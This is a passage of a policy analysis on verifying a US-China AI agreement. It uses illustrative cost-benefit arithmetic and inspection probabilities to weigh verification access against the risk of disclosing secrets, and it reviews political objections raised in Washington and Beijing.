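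If five of a year's 50 suspicious tremors were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Real inspectors would choose better than at random, but a determined cheat might also hold fewer tests.

Scientists can supply those percentages, but whether 28% is enough is a political judgment. Daley presents this as Nancy Gallagher's argument in her history of nuclear verification. Technical evidence limits that judgment, because instruments miss small explosions and cheating costs money. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and call the result "adequate" verification.

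The same numbers would matter in an AI agreement. If China has seven advanced developers, as Remler counted, seven visits a year would reach all of them. If only one had crossed the threshold, visiting three different companies chosen at random would have a 43% chance of including it.

### The research-share clause with more access

The acceptance test from the previous section weighs the benefit of a clause, 10 units here, against the expected costs of misses, false alarms and disclosure. Suppose managed access and sampled records cut Washington's chance of a miss to 30% and Beijing's to 15%. Disclosure now costs each government 3 units instead of 1:

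Washington: 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 + 3 = 9.5

Beijing: 0.15 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 + 3 = 6.5

Both totals are below 10, so both governments accept a clause that Washington had refused. The extra access raises Beijing's total by one unit, so Beijing would prefer the original clause, but Washington won't sign it.

Washington's other losses total 6.5, so it refuses again once its loss from disclosure reaches 3.5. Beijing would keep accepting until its loss from disclosure reached 6.5. Washington gains from further access only if each extra unit of disclosure cuts its chance of a miss by more than five percentage points.

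| Access | Chance of a miss (Washington, Beijing) | Cost of disclosure to each | Washington's total | Beijing's total | Do both accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations only | 60%, 20% | 1 | 13.5 | 5.5 | No |
| Managed access and sampled records | 30%, 15% | 3 | 9.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Resident inspectors with full records | 20%, 10% | 6 | 10.5 | 8.5 | No |

On these illustrative numbers, Washington refuses both the weakest and the strongest inspections.

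### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that is better at spotting forbidden work is also better at drawing other conclusions from the same data, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments. A government also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data its rival has stored. If better software cut Washington's chance of missing forbidden work from 30% to 28% but raised the harm from disclosure from 3 to 4, Washington's total would rise to 10.1 and it would refuse.

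Politics can then make matters worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it hands over, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and increase the fear of spying.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also says designers should test how much the answers reveal when combined with satellite images or job advertisements. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but notes that this doesn't prove a whole inspection system could resist a hostile state.

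He also wants the two sides to jointly test claims about cheating, under assumptions agreed in advance, with independent replication and published error ranges. That would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical doubt whenever a deal comes close. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. AI negotiators would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Any agreement would also need a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections.

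Daley expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible "without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets." If the tools work as Harack hopes, disclosure would carry little risk and Washington could accept much more monitoring. Most of the tools are still prototypes or proposals, so Daley's caution is the better guide for an agreement in the next few years.

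### Unequal duties

China could disclose more than the United States, because Washington needs Chinese research records more than Beijing needs American ones. Suppose the loss from disclosure is 4 units for Beijing and 2 for Washington, Washington's chance of a miss stays at 30%, and Beijing's returns to 20%. Both totals are then 8.5, which leaves each government a margin of 1.5 units. Under equal duties, Washington's margin was only half a unit.

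An openly lopsided deal would be hard to defend in China, where people still resent the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the nineteenth century. A rule with the same wording for both countries would be easier to accept. The INF Treaty set the same limit of zero for both sides, although the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846. An AI agreement could require every company to show inspectors whatever it hadn't already published about its use of AI in research. OpenAI and Anthropic would receive fewer inspection visits than a company that published nothing, and Chinese companies could reduce the number they received by publishing more.

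The governments could also trade different kinds of access. American companies would submit unreleased models to joint tests, and Chinese companies would open their experiment records. Each country would reveal what the other finds hardest to see, which might suit both but would also make each side's concession more painful.

### Objections in Washington

On September 26, 2026, two days after meeting President Xi at the White House, President Trump rejected the idea of joining efforts with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Reuters' *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). He also said China wanted to "stop our progress." Three days later he said governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

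The argument has some force, since a country that expects to stay ahead has less to gain from an agreement. In the worked example with managed access, Washington would refuse if it valued the clause at 9 instead of 10. But American companies already reveal a good deal about their research, and Washington gets nothing from Beijing in return. Trump's confidence that the United States leads "by a lot" also rests on limited evidence about what Chinese companies keep to themselves. Inspections could confirm the lead or give early warning that it was shrinking. His remarks may not reflect his final position, since the two leaders met again in November.

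### Objections in Beijing

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, writes that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and that problems with verification and trust complicate arms control talks. He is not writing about commercial laboratories, but the more Beijing treats advanced AI as a strategic capability, the more his warning applies to them.

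Beijing has practical reasons to worry too. Inspectors who counted chips could find smuggled Nvidia processors, and Washington could use that to tighten export controls. The agreement could forbid that use, but Beijing would have to trust American officials to ignore what they had learned. Chips with built-in monitoring would raise similar suspicions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers called for location tracking.

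IFP concedes that foreign governments may trust a verification tool less if the US government helped build it. Ideally, several governments would take part in the research or at least be able to follow it, although IFP thinks speed probably matters more. Putting speed first might be a mistake if Beijing then refused to install the resulting tools.

Joint tests of models may be the easiest place to start, because they don't require foreign inspectors to enter Chinese laboratories. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, wants the two countries to support joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing. Beijing would gain more from such tests than Washington would, which gives Washington a reason to ask for research records in exchange.
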